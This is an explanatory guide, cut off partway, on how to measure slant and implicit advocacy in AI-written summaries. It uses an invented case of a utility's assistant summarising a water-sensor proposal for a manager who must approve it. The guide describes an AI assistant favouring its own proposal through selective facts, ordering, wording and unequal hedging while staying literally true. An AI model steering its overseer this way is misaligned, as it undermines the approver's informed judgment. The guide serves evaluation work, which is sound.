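# How to measure slant and implicit advocacy in AI-generated explanations

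## What slant is and how a true summary can carry it

Slant is a systematic tendency of a text to favour one side of an open question, compared with a stated baseline that counts as zero slant. Researchers have studied it in newspapers and broadcasts for decades. It now matters for AI-written text too, because people ask AI systems to summarise evidence they have no time to read, and because AI agents propose actions and explain them to a person who must approve or reject them, often with no other information. Checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal the slant in an explanation whose sentences are all true.

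*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares the opening paragraphs that three outlets published about one battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News wrote that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis" while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that American commanders had no proof of the number and that the only corpses at the local hospital were civilians. All three outlets worked from the same facts. The paper attributes the differences to omission, word choice, and how much credibility each outlet gave the military as a source.

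### An invented case: the water sensors

The following case and its figures are invented. A water utility uses an AI assistant to prepare decisions. The assistant proposes replacing manual water sampling with continuous sensors, and an operations manager has ten minutes to approve or reject the plan. The assistant writes its summary from a dossier, the full set of 12 source facts, six for the proposal and six against.

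| For the sensors | Against the sensors |
|---|---|
| Sensors take a reading every 15 minutes; crews sample each site once a week. | Sensors cannot detect bacteria; laboratory tests of manual samples can. |
| In a one-year trial, sensors caught nine real drops in chlorine; weekly samples caught three of the nine. | Of 40 alarms in the trial, 31 were false. |
| An alarm reaches the control room within minutes; laboratory results take two days. | Two of the 12 trial sensors failed within the year. |
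| Crews would spend 1,100 fewer hours a year on sampling rounds. | Buying and installing the sensors would cost $900,000. |
| Crews would no longer have to climb into eight underground chambers. | Each sensor needs calibration every month. |
| The finance team estimates that running costs would fall by $120,000 a year. | The regulator has not decided whether to accept sensor readings as proof of compliance. |

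The manager sees a paragraph or two and never opens the dossier.

### Slant, error and open recommendation

Implicit advocacy means arguing for a conclusion through selection, order or wording, without stating a recommendation. If the assistant wrote that the sensors detect bacteria, that would be a factual error, which anyone holding the dossier could correct. If it wrote "I recommend approval, mainly because detection is faster", that would be an open recommendation, and the manager could ask for the other side or discount the advice. Implicit advocacy is harder to discount because the manager does not know it is there.

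AI companies already make this distinction in their own standards. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* distinguishes "personal political expression", where a model presents a political opinion as its own, from "asymmetric coverage", which concerns selective emphasis. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature" among the ways a model can deceive by creating a false impression. (An implicature is something a sentence suggests without stating it.) Claude may still share its views openly. It may also choose what to emphasise out of kindness, for instance with someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness, as long as it does not deceive them. But the rule against deception concerns what Claude *tries* to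 do, and an outside evaluator sees only what Claude writes. Slant is more practical to measure because it does not require intention.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) point out in *Frame In, Frame Out* that the usual automatic checks on summaries cover factuality, coherence and coverage. A summary can pass all of them and still favour a particular reading. One of their examples concerns meat sold in South Africa. The human-written summary names the animals (donkey, water buffalo and goat) and credits a study. A model's summary of the same article replaces these details with a judgment, describing the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi hold that both summaries can be compatible with the facts, which is a little generous to the model because "growing" is itself a claim about a trend.

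They call such a summary "framed", meaning that it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens. The label doesn't record which conclusion the lens favours, and a set of framed summaries is slanted only if they push readers in the same direction.

### The means

The most basic way to slant a summary is through the choice of facts, because every summary has to leave some out. With room for six true facts, the assistant can include four that favour the sensors and two that count against them.

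Omission needs separate attention because one missing fact can matter more than several that remain. A summary with three facts on each side looks balanced, but if it leaves out the point about bacteria, the manager loses what may be the best reason to keep sampling by hand. Whole options can also be left out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes the American news debate before the Gulf War as a choice between war soon and sanctions with war probably later, with negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait left out. The sensor proposal has a similar gap. It presents sensors and manual sampling as alternatives, though the utility could run both. No fact in the dossier covers that option, so comparing the summary with the dossier will not reveal the omission.

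Order can affect a reader's impression even when the content stays the same. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people thought better of someone described as "compassionate, stubborn, and envious" than of someone described with the same traits in reverse order. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large replication that found about 7% more positive descriptors when a positive trait came first. The effect persisted when participants were told that a computer had ordered the list at random, so they were not simply assuming that the speaker had put the most important trait first. These studies used lists of a person's traits, and a paragraph about sensors may work differently. Still, a summary that opens with the nine chlorine drops and mentions the false alarms only in its last line is worth checking for slant.

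People usually think of evaluative wording first. "The utility still relies on outdated manual sampling" contains one fact and two judgments, "still" and "outdated". Labels can also slant a summary, but less visibly. In experiments that Flusberg and colleagues review, people ate less meat when it was described as coming from a "factory farm" rather than a "humane family farm", and they spent more of an unexpected payment when it was called a "bonus" rather than a "rebate". The assistant has a similar choice between "upgrade" and "replacement".

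A summary can also carry slant through its choice of grammatical agent, the person or thing that a sentence presents as doing the action. Readers in one experiment assigned more blame and financial liability for an accident after reading a description like "she toppled the candle" than after one like "the candle toppled". In the sensor case, "crews missed six of the nine chlorine drops" places the fault with the staff, while "six of the nine drops fell between weekly samples" places it with the schedule. The dossier supports both sentences, but the first makes replacing the crews' work sound more urgent.

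Sentence structure can also set a standard of comparison, sometimes against the writer's wishes. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths, worded either as girls doing as well as boys or as boys doing as well as girls. They then asked which group was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had influenced the answer. Among the 29% who did not name the comparison as an influence, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. Among those who did name it, the gap was smaller, at 51% against 29%. By the same logic, an assistant that called the sensors "just as good as manual sampling" would make manual sampling the standard, and might slightly weaken the case for its own proposal.

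Unequal hedging means stating one side's points firmly and the other side's with qualifications. The sentence "The sensors will save $120,000 a year, although some alarms may prove unreliable" presents the saving as certain and the false alarms as only possible, but in the dossier the saving is an estimate and the false alarms are a count, 31 out of 40. Tense has a similar effect. Flusberg and colleagues cite a study in which readers judged a result more important and more general when it was stated in the present tense, as in "group discussion improves lie detection", than in the past tense, with "improved". Likewise, "Sensors catch chlorine drops" implies more than "the sensors caught nine chlorine drops in the trial".

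### Equivalent frames and emphasis frames

A frame is one of several ways to present the same facts, each of which makes a different reading stand out more. Researchers commonly divide frames into two kinds.

Equivalent frames have the same literal meaning. The standard example is ground beef labeled "75% lean" or "25% fat". If either label is true, the other must be, yet people rate the beef higher when it is labeled "75% lean", even after tasting it. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, caution that logically equivalent descriptions may still convey different things through information leakage, which is what a reader can reasonably infer from the writer's choice of frame.

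Emphasis frames highlight different facts or considerations from the same material. Entman cites survey research on attitudes toward people with AIDS, in which a majority supported their rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Two emphasis frames for the sensors might be "faster warning and safer crews" and "$900,000 for equipment that cannot find bacteria". Neither implies the other, and a manager could accept both.

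Flusberg and colleagues find the division into emphasis and equivalent frames too coarse, because it groups dozens of techniques together and fits some of them badly. They prefer to sort frames by the feature of language that changes. The division is still useful for measurement. An emphasis frame changes which facts appear in the summary, so an evaluator can detect it by counting facts. Counting doesn't detect an equivalent frame, which changes only how a fact is worded. "Ten of the 12 trial sensors ran all year" and "two of the 12 trial sensors failed within the year" report the same result, but a person sorting facts by side could easily put the first under "for" and the second under "against". The evaluator should therefore assign each dossier fact to a side before reading any summary, and keep that assignment however the assistant words the fact.

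### Selection and salience

Entman explains how such choices can together make an argument. He defines framing as picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and giving them more salience, so that the text promotes a particular view of the matter. Information is more salient when the audience finds it more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make it so through placement, repetition, or links to familiar symbols.

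A frame can contain up to four elements: a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. A text can leave some of these out, which makes implicit advocacy possible. Suppose the sensor summary begins with the danger of slow detection and names weekly sampling as the cause. It doesn't need to recommend a remedy, because only one is under consideration and the manager will supply it. If the summary had begun with the question of how best to spend $900,000 on water safety, the same 12 facts would have looked like material for a comparison.

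Entman argues that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not make a rival interpretation equally salient. He also criticises researchers who add up the positive and negative statements in a text as if all had equal influence. Salience also depends partly on the reader, who may notice an obscure remark that fits their beliefs and miss a prominent one. A frame in the text therefore may not affect its audience, and measuring the size of any effect on decisions requires experiments with readers.

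### The lean score

Counting is still the natural place to start, provided the evaluator remembers that second warning. The lean score is the number of facts kept for the proposal minus the number kept against it, divided by all facts kept:

lean score = (for − against) / (for + against)

It runs from −1, when every fact kept is against the proposal, to +1, when every fact kept is for it.

Suppose the utility has its assistant write 50 summaries of the dossier under identical conditions. A single summary could tilt by accident, and slant is a tendency, so one text is not enough. Each appearance of a fact in a summary counts once. Across the 50 summaries the assistant keeps 200 facts for the sensors and 120 against:

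(200 − 120) / (200 + 120) = 80 / 320 = 0.25

The average summary thus holds 6.4 facts, four in favour and 2.4 against. Each side's six facts could have appeared a total of 300 times across the 50 summaries. The assistant included the facts in favour 67% of the time and the facts against 40% of the time.

The dossier scores (6 − 6) / 12 = 0. If its balance is the baseline, the summaries slant towards the sensors by 0.25. But having six facts on each side doesn't mean the two sides carry equal weight, and someone who thinks the bacteria point is decisive would choose a different baseline.

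The score also counts every kept fact equally. It is the same whether a summary opens with the bacteria point or puts it in a subordinate clause at the end, and whether it states the point bluntly or hedges it. A score of 0.25 therefore measures only the selection of facts. A summary could score zero and still favour the sensors through its order, wording and hedging.

A full measurement goes through these steps:

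1. State the open question and choose the baseline.
2. Generate repeated summaries under identical conditions, and record how much they vary.
3. Compare the summaries with the dossier: compute the lean score, then examine order, wording, agents and hedges.
4. Change the request or the source in one respect, and check whether the summary changes.
5. Assign readers at random to different summaries and compare their decisions.
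6. Ask people on opposing sides to rate the balance.
7. Run classifiers and model graders, and check them against human judgments.
8. Weigh the results together and report a verdict with its uncertainty.

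## Choosing a baseline when no summary is neutral

The utility can learn little from a lean score of 0.25 until someone decides what a fair summary would score. Any summary of the sensor dossier used as a baseline, even one meant to be neutral, reflects its writer's choice of facts and words, and readers draw conclusions from that choice. Research on framing explains how readers draw these conclusions and why careful writing doesn't reliably prevent it.

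### How a choice of words leaks information

A cup that is half full is also half empty. For decades psychologists assumed that a rational person would respond to both descriptions in the same way, because neither can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that this assumption overlooks the speaker. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A fact reaches a reader through someone who stated it, and that person had to pick one wording from many equivalent ones.
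2. People don't pick at random. Their choice depends partly on their reference point, which is the level they started from, expected or consider normal. They tend to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full.
3. A reader who senses this pattern can work backwards from the wording to the reference point.
4. If the reference point matters to the reader's decision, a rational reader should take it into account.

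Logically equivalent frames can convey different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames "information equivalent" when listeners can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which frame the speaker prefers.

The step from wording to reference point is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let C be a background condition, such as "this cup used to be full", and let A and B be the two frames. If speakers use A more often when C holds than when it doesn't, then C is more probable after A than after B:

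P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Hearing A multiplies the odds of C by P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C), which is greater than 1. Hearing B multiplies them by a number smaller than 1.

Sher and McKenzie agree that "the cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are equivalent as facts about the cup, but they point out that the listener also knows which sentence the speaker used. "She said half full" is not equivalent to "she said half empty", so a listener can reasonably draw different conclusions from the two. Experimenters had treated their wordings as if participants learned only the fact described, and not also how someone chose to describe it.

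Sher and McKenzie used dice to test the speaker's side of the argument. Some participants got a die with one black side and five white sides, and others got one with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so the results were often unexpected. Each participant rolled six times and then described the outcome. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

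These percentages show how much a listener could learn from the wording. Suppose the listener cannot see the die and thinks black is equally likely to be rare or common. After hearing "black came up three out of six times", the listener should put the probability that black is rare at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. After hearing the same rolls described in terms of white, the listener should put it at 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

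A frame can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In another of their experiments, participants read about a research team described as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate, and then described the team to a supervisor. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely than the others to give the success rate instead of the failure rate. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. It is close to implicit advocacy, except that nobody in the experiment had set out to argue for anything.

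They found a similar pattern in preliminary work on a choice between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other offers a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Participants first said which they preferred, then described both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

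Speakers have other habits too, which makes the leaked information harder to interpret. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, study the tendency to name whichever part of a whole is larger. A writer might therefore say "ten of the 12 trial sensors ran all year" because that is a good result by the standards of the trade, or only because ten is more than two.

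### Whether readers pick it up

Listeners respond to these patterns, often without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty cup, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they had not guessed what the experiment was about.

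A basketball study reviewed by McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* gives better evidence that inference causes the framing effect. People valued a player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than that he "missed 60%". A second group estimated what share of shots a typical player makes, and their estimates were lower when the description said "made". A third group read both percentages, along with one of the second group's estimates. Their ratings showed a similar shift, even though the description they read didn't favor either frame. Basketball experts, who already knew how well a typical player shoots, showed a much smaller effect, but they were no less susceptible than anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

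Holmes and colleagues, whose experiments showed that comparing girls and boys at maths can set one group up as the standard, also tested how well participants detect implied messages. Participants read about a journalist who believed that one invented group was better than another at some skill, and chose the sentence the journalist would be more likely to write. Other questions gave them the sentence and asked them to infer the belief. Across two preregistered experiments with 1,593 participants, people who did better on this test were more likely to accept the implied message about maths. In the first experiment, those who accepted it answered 80% of the test questions correctly, compared with 70% for those who didn't. The difference is modest, but it is evidence against the idea that framing works mainly on inattentive readers.

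Some participants seem to have inferred the message and rejected it. Those who said the comparison had influenced their answer were at least as good at detecting implications as other participants, but the comparison influenced them less when it matched a stereotype. This difference disappeared when the comparison was between children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom there was no stereotype to resist, so skill at detecting implications did not protect readers who had no reason to object.

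Distrust of the speaker can be that reason. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one student, the sender, chose a frame and the other, the guesser, guessed the reference point behind it. When both scored for a correct guess, the frames were informative and the guessers used them. In later rounds, the sender scored only when the guesser was wrong. Senders then stopped choosing frames consistently, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. Every pair played the cooperative rounds first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the change.

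*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect was consistently weaker when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally weaker when the speaker seemed to have less freedom to choose a frame. The second finding fits the leakage account poorly, because a speaker with no choice of frame reveals nothing by using it, and a fully rational listener should ignore it. Some of the effect may come from the words themselves, or people may be slow to adjust.

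An operations manager will usually see the utility's own assistant as on the same side, which is when framing had the most influence in these experiments.

### Whether a writer can stop the leak

A summary leaks information only if the writer's choice of frame depends on something that is relevant to the decision and that the reader doesn't already know. The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* notes that one can usually establish logical equivalence by inspection, but that establishing information equivalence requires studying how speakers actually choose their frames. Nobody has done such a study for most summaries, and someone who reads a summary for lack of time to read the dossier is unlikely to know the background, so it would be unwise to assume that a summary leaks nothing.

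Writers often try to solve the problem by giving both frames, as in "ten of the 12 sensors ran all year and two failed". This sometimes works. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Kühberger in which the framing effect in the disease problem vanished once the description of the certain option included both how many people would be saved and how many would not. But readers who see both frames may not end up halfway between those who see only one or the other. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both survival and mortality rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw survival rates alone. Only those who saw mortality rates alone were less inclined to choose it. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a study with the same pattern, where only the negative frame made a more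 toxic but more effective treatment less desirable. It also describes a study in which readers who saw survival alone made different choices from readers who also saw deaths and their causes.

If the baseline is a version that gives both the positive and the negative frame, an evaluator might find that the positive frame alone has no slant and the negative frame alone has a great deal. The writer of that version also has to decide which frame to put first. Giving both frames works only when they are equivalent, meaning that they state the same fact in different words. Emphasis frames select different facts, so giving every frame would mean including all the relevant facts.

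Choosing the frame at random breaks the link between the wording and the writer's views. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, random assignment makes the frames in an experiment uninformative. But readers who don't know that the frame was chosen at random will still draw inferences from it, which will now be false, and telling them may not help much. Ghasemi and colleagues found only an occasional benefit from limiting the speaker's choice, and the order of a list of traits affected people even when they knew that a computer had shuffled it. Randomisation also balances texts only across many readers, but the manager reads just one summary, worded either as "ten ran" or as "two failed".

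### When the reader is right to be moved

According to the leakage argument, a reader moved by a frame may have learned something true, so zero slant cannot be defined as no effect on the reader. Suppose most water sensors fail within a year, and the assistant wrote "ten of the 12 ran all year" because that is an unusually good result. A manager who then views these sensors more favourably has made a correct inference from an incomplete text. McKenzie and colleagues argue that ignoring the frame can even be a mistake. When they asked participants whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", just over half thought being influenced was in the patient's best interest.

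The argument holds only if the choice of wording reliably reflects the facts. Doctors who say "80% cured" usually have some idea of what other treatments achieve. An AI assistant has learned from human writing and may reproduce the same patterns, but it could also write "ten ran all year" with no information about how often sensors fail. The manager would then draw the usual inference from a sentence that doesn't support it. An evaluator therefore needs to check both whether the wording changed readers' judgments and whether what they inferred was true.

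The manager may infer that the assistant favours the sensors. That can be true and still be a poor reason to buy them, unless the assistant's preference rests on evidence the manager lacks.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about persuasion in general. If a developer trained a model until its answers had no effect on how people intend to vote, the model would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds even when they should.

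### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue on broader grounds that no AI system can be politically neutral, meaning impartial between political viewpoints. Their theoretical argument is that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. The political spectrum also has no neutral point, because a moderate view is still a view, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that an answer is neutral either, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Their technical argument is that people with opinions produce the training data and rate the answers. A model's output also varies between runs, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular user.

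"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible, But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. It describes eight approximations, each with a drawback.

| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer. | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is a bias. |
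| Avoidance | The system offers related information and leaves the question open. | The user may be confused, or take a stated figure as an endorsement. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views. | The answer is long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable. |
| Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased. | The label does not remove the bias. |
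| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and comparable topics alike. | Answers are less personal and may still be biased. |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's own bias. | Users hear their existing views confirmed. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases. | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed by it. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases. | Users face contradictory answers and too much information. |

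Fisher and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument. A narrower neutrality may be possible, in which political principles are not based on the superiority of one way of life, provided everyone accepts that this too depends on values such as tolerance. Approximating neutrality may also be undesirable, because some people prefer a model that shares their opinions, companies have a right to free speech, and pursuing balance can bring in poor information.

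Parts of the impossibility argument are weaker for summaries than for opinions. A moderate position is still a position, but a summary can report two positions without adopting a third. The point about silence also applies to summaries. If the assistant refused to summarise the sensor proposal, the manager would probably keep the present system, so refusing would favour manual sampling.

The larger difficulty is that "closer to neutral" requires a baseline, and the eight approximations imply different ones. Fisher and colleagues' test of four leading models of the time, all since superseded, shows how the baseline determines whether even-handedness counts as neutral. They chose the response they wanted for each type of question, and they acknowledge that the choice was subjective. Presenting several views was one of the approved responses to questions of political opinion, but they wanted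 a direct answer to questions about universal human rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore fell short on the 68.8% of human rights questions where it presented several views.

### Seven candidate baselines

Evaluators of summaries have at least seven baselines to choose from.

| Baseline | A summary has zero slant when | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| The dossier's own balance | it keeps the two sides' facts in the same proportion as the dossier | fairly compiled dossiers whose facts matter about equally |
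| Weight of the evidence | each side gets room in proportion to the strength of its case | factual questions that experts can judge |
| A human-written text | it leans as far as people's summaries of the same facts | deciding whether AI should take over a writing task |
| Mirrored cases | it treats each side the same way when the two swap places | comparing rival parties, groups or products |
| Equal approval | opposed groups approve of it equally and as highly as possible | disputes about values between known camps |
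| An editorial standard | it meets every requirement on a written list | routine checks of many texts |
| The fully informed reader | its readers decide as they would after seeing everything | costly or irreversible decisions |

**The dossier's own balance** is the baseline that takes the least work, since it needs only a count. But the count depends on how the compiler divided the material into facts. The sensor dossier treats "buying and installing the sensors would cost $900,000" as one fact. If the compiler had listed the purchase and the installation separately, there would be seven facts against the sensors, and the dossier's lean would change from zero to (6 − 7) / 13, or about −0.08, with no new information. An evaluator who uses this baseline also inherits any gaps in the dossier, such as its omission of the option to run sensors and manual sampling together.

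This baseline can also reward false balance, presenting two sides as equally strong when the evidence favours one. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead readers about how credible a view is. For example, a dossier could easily contain six statements in favour of a flat earth and six against. A summary with three of each would score zero for slant against that dossier but would badly misinform its reader.

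**Weight of the evidence** is the natural correction, since it lets a summary favor one side when the facts do. But someone has to assign the weights, and that person largely determines the verdict. Experts can judge how serious it is that sensors cannot detect bacteria, but they have no special authority on how many saved working hours would make up for it, because that depends on the utility's values. An evaluator can reasonably criticize a summary for false balance on the facts, but much less reasonably for false balance on values.

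Stray offers a different rule, which gives space to positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. This would exclude most nonsense for lack of time. But a belief's popularity doesn't determine whether it is true, so the rule cannot replace judging the evidence.

**A human-written text** gives the evaluator something concrete to compare with, but it is seldom neutral, as the three reports of the battle in Samarra showed. Wikipedia is a common choice because its editors work under a neutrality policy. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared for its own test of political bias do not score zero. This baseline measures whether the assistant slants more than the people whose work it replaces, which may be what a utility considering that replacement wants to know. But if the utility's engineers have been pushing for sensors for years, their briefs will make an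 enthusiastic assistant look fair.

**Mirrored cases** let an evaluator measure slant without defining a neutral summary. Under Fisher and colleagues' uniform neutrality, a system asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. In the sensor case, the evaluator could invent a utility that already uses sensors and is considering a return to manual sampling. If the summaries lean towards the proposal by 0.25 both times, the assistant favours whatever is proposed, not sensors in particular. Its measured slant between the two technologies would be zero, yet each manager would have read a one-sided summary. Real cases are also rarely exact mirrors. A utility that already has sensors has already spent the $900,000, so that cost no longer counts in the same way. When the facts differ, treating both cases equally may create false balance.

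**Equal approval**, Stray's proposal, adapts Wikipedia's policy of judging a text by whether the main participants in a dispute could agree that it presents their views fairly. The evaluator surveys people on each side and asks whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether they like it. The best text is the one with the highest approval rate that all sides reach together. Stray suggests that this rate could be only 20% for a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile.

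Stray expects the answer with the highest approval to be rigorous too, provided the participants care about accuracy, which is a lot to assume. Both sides could approve of a summary that omits a fact neither of them knows. The sensor proposal also has no obvious sides to survey, so the evaluator would have to decide whether the field crews, the laboratory staff and the finance team count.

**An editorial standard** replaces the judgment of balance with a list of requirements. In medicine, for example, standards for patient decision aids, the leaflets and tools that help people choose between treatments, require balanced presentation. Yet *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, a literature review, notes that there is little clarity about what balance is or how to determine it. Checklists can still reveal gross failures. *Decision aids that support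 decisions about prenatal testing for Down syndrome* examined 20 aids and found that eight described both the positive and the negative features of each option. But a checklist records only whether something is present, so a sensor summary that spent five sentences on the benefits and half a sentence on the costs would pass.

**The fully informed reader** is the most demanding baseline, and the closest to what people usually want from a summary. If 40% of managers who read the whole dossier approve the plan, a summary has zero slant when 40% of its readers approve too. Unlike a rule against persuasion, this baseline allows a summary to change minds when the full facts would have done so. It also reflects the effects of order, wording and leaked information, which a count of facts leaves out.

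The main drawbacks are the time and participants required, but there is also a problem of principle. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone with only a rough sense of how much money staff safety is worth may have no best option, and could approve or reject the same plan without making an error. Fully informed readers could then reasonably make a range of decisions, so a small difference between two groups need not mean that either was misled. A poor summary might also produce the right approval rate by accident, if leaving out the bacteria and the saving in running costs pushed readers in opposite directions.

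### The sensor case under different baselines

The baseline that the evaluator subtracts determines how much of the assistant's 0.25 counts as slant. All of it counts if the baseline is the dossier's own balance. The figures for the other two baselines are invented, like the rest of the case.

Suppose ten of the utility's engineers each write a brief containing six facts. Together they use 33 facts for the sensors and 27 against. Their average lean is (33 − 27) / 60 = 0.10, and the assistant's lean is 0.15 higher.

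Finally, a panel of experts divides 100 points among the 12 facts by importance and gives 60 to the facts in favour. If each side deserves space in proportion to its points, a fair summary would lean by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The excess is then 0.05, which might be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between summaries.

| Baseline | Fair lean | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| The dossier's own balance | 0.00 | 0.25 |
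| Human briefs | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weight assigned by experts | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The expert figure is the least secure of the three. If individual experts give the favourable facts anywhere from 50 to 70 points, the fair lean runs from zero to 0.40, a range that includes the assistant's 0.25. The same panel's points can also support a finding of almost no slant or of a good deal, depending on how the evaluator uses them. Counting facts gives the excess of 0.05 and measures how the assistant divided the space between the two sides. Adding up the points that each side's facts carry measures how much of each case reached the manager. If the points are spread evenly within each side, a favourable fact is worth 10 and an unfavourable one about 6.7, so the 200 favourable facts that the assistant kept are worth 2,000 points and the 120 unfavourable ones 800. The weighted lean is then (2,000 − 800) /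 2,800, or 0.43, which exceeds the fair 0.20 by 0.23.

All of these calculations are correct, so an evaluator who has already seen the 0.25 can choose the baseline that gives the result they want. The company that sells the assistant could count facts against the expert weights and report 0.05, while a rival could use the dossier's balance and report 0.25. Both reports would be accurate, but the choice of baseline would slant each one.

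For this reason the evaluator has to write down the baseline, and the reason for choosing it, before seeing any results. The same applies to the rules for dividing the dossier into facts and for using any weights. Experts should assign their weights before reading the assistant's summaries. The choice of baseline should depend on the utility's purpose. The evaluator should use human briefs if the question is whether to replace the people who write them, and expert weights if the manager needs an accurate picture of the case. If two baselines seem equally suitable, the evaluator can name both in advance and report both results, even if they disagree.

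## Comparing the summary with its source

Once the baseline is in writing, the evaluator can check which of the dossier's facts reach the reader. The work has four steps:

1. Split the dossier into single facts, each of which someone could check on its own.
2. Before anyone sees a summary, have people who know the subject label each fact by the side it supports and by how much it matters.
3. Generate many summaries with the same request and settings.
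4. For each summary, record which facts it keeps, where they stand, and whether it states them as firmly as the dossier does.

A person can split the sensor dossier into single facts by hand. For longer sources, evaluators often use a language model, and a second model checking its work may miss mistakes. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of answers drawn from politically framed articles, had one model check 300 facts that another had extracted. The checker marked 97.7% as supported by the answers and 95% as single facts. A person who checked 50 of them blind marked only 88% as supported and 86% as single.

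Which side a fact supports depends on who is deciding. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 hypothetical decisions, each with three facts for and three against, and assigned the facts to sides based on the decision-maker's needs. To check these assignments, they showed a language model the situation and one unlabelled fact at a time, and it chose the intended side 95% of the time. If two people disagree about which side a fact supports, the evaluator can mark it neutral and leave it out of the count.

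Importance and coverage need separate labels. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, judges separately whether a sentence belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. It learns what belongs from clinicians' past summaries, which saves labour but also copies the clinicians' habits. If a utility's engineers never mentioned calibration, a system trained on their summaries would rate calibration as unimportant. OmitEHR's three-level scale for coverage (absent, indirectly reflected and directly stated) is worth borrowing, because the evaluator doesn't have to force "some alarms may need checking" into a yes or a no.

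A model can also match summaries to facts, with some risk. In a manual check of 600 matching decisions, Giannouris and colleagues agreed with their model on 97.8%, but most of those were easy cases where the fact was plainly absent. The model found 54 of the 65 matches identified in the human check, and it mainly missed compressed paraphrases. If an assistant compresses the facts against a proposal more than the facts for it, such a matcher will exaggerate the gap between the sides.

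The table gives invented counts for the assistant's 50 summaries. The panel has marked four facts as decisive, two on each side.

| Fact | Side | Summaries that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors caught nine chlorine drops, weekly samples three (decisive) | For | 47 |
| A reading every 15 minutes | For | 44 |
| Alarms within minutes, laboratory results in two days (decisive) | For | 38 |
| Running costs down by an estimated $120,000 a year | For | 31 |
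| 1,100 fewer crew hours a year | For | 26 |
| No more climbing into underground chambers | For | 14 |
| $900,000 to buy and install | Against | 46 |
| 31 of 40 alarms false | Against | 24 |
| Monthly calibration | Against | 17 |
| Regulator undecided on compliance (decisive) | Against | 13 |
| Two of 12 trial sensors failed | Against | 11 |
| Sensors cannot detect bacteria (decisive) | Against | 9 |

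A record of hedging goes beside these counts because they don't show whether hedging is unequal. It would be unequal if, for example, 22 of the 31 summaries that mention the saving dropped the word "estimated", while 15 of the 24 that mention the false alarms replaced the figure with "some".

### The inclusion gap and the odds ratio

Three numbers summarise the table:

inclusion rate = mentions kept / mentions possible, for each side

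inclusion gap = rate for − rate against

odds ratio = (kept for / dropped for) / (kept against / dropped against)

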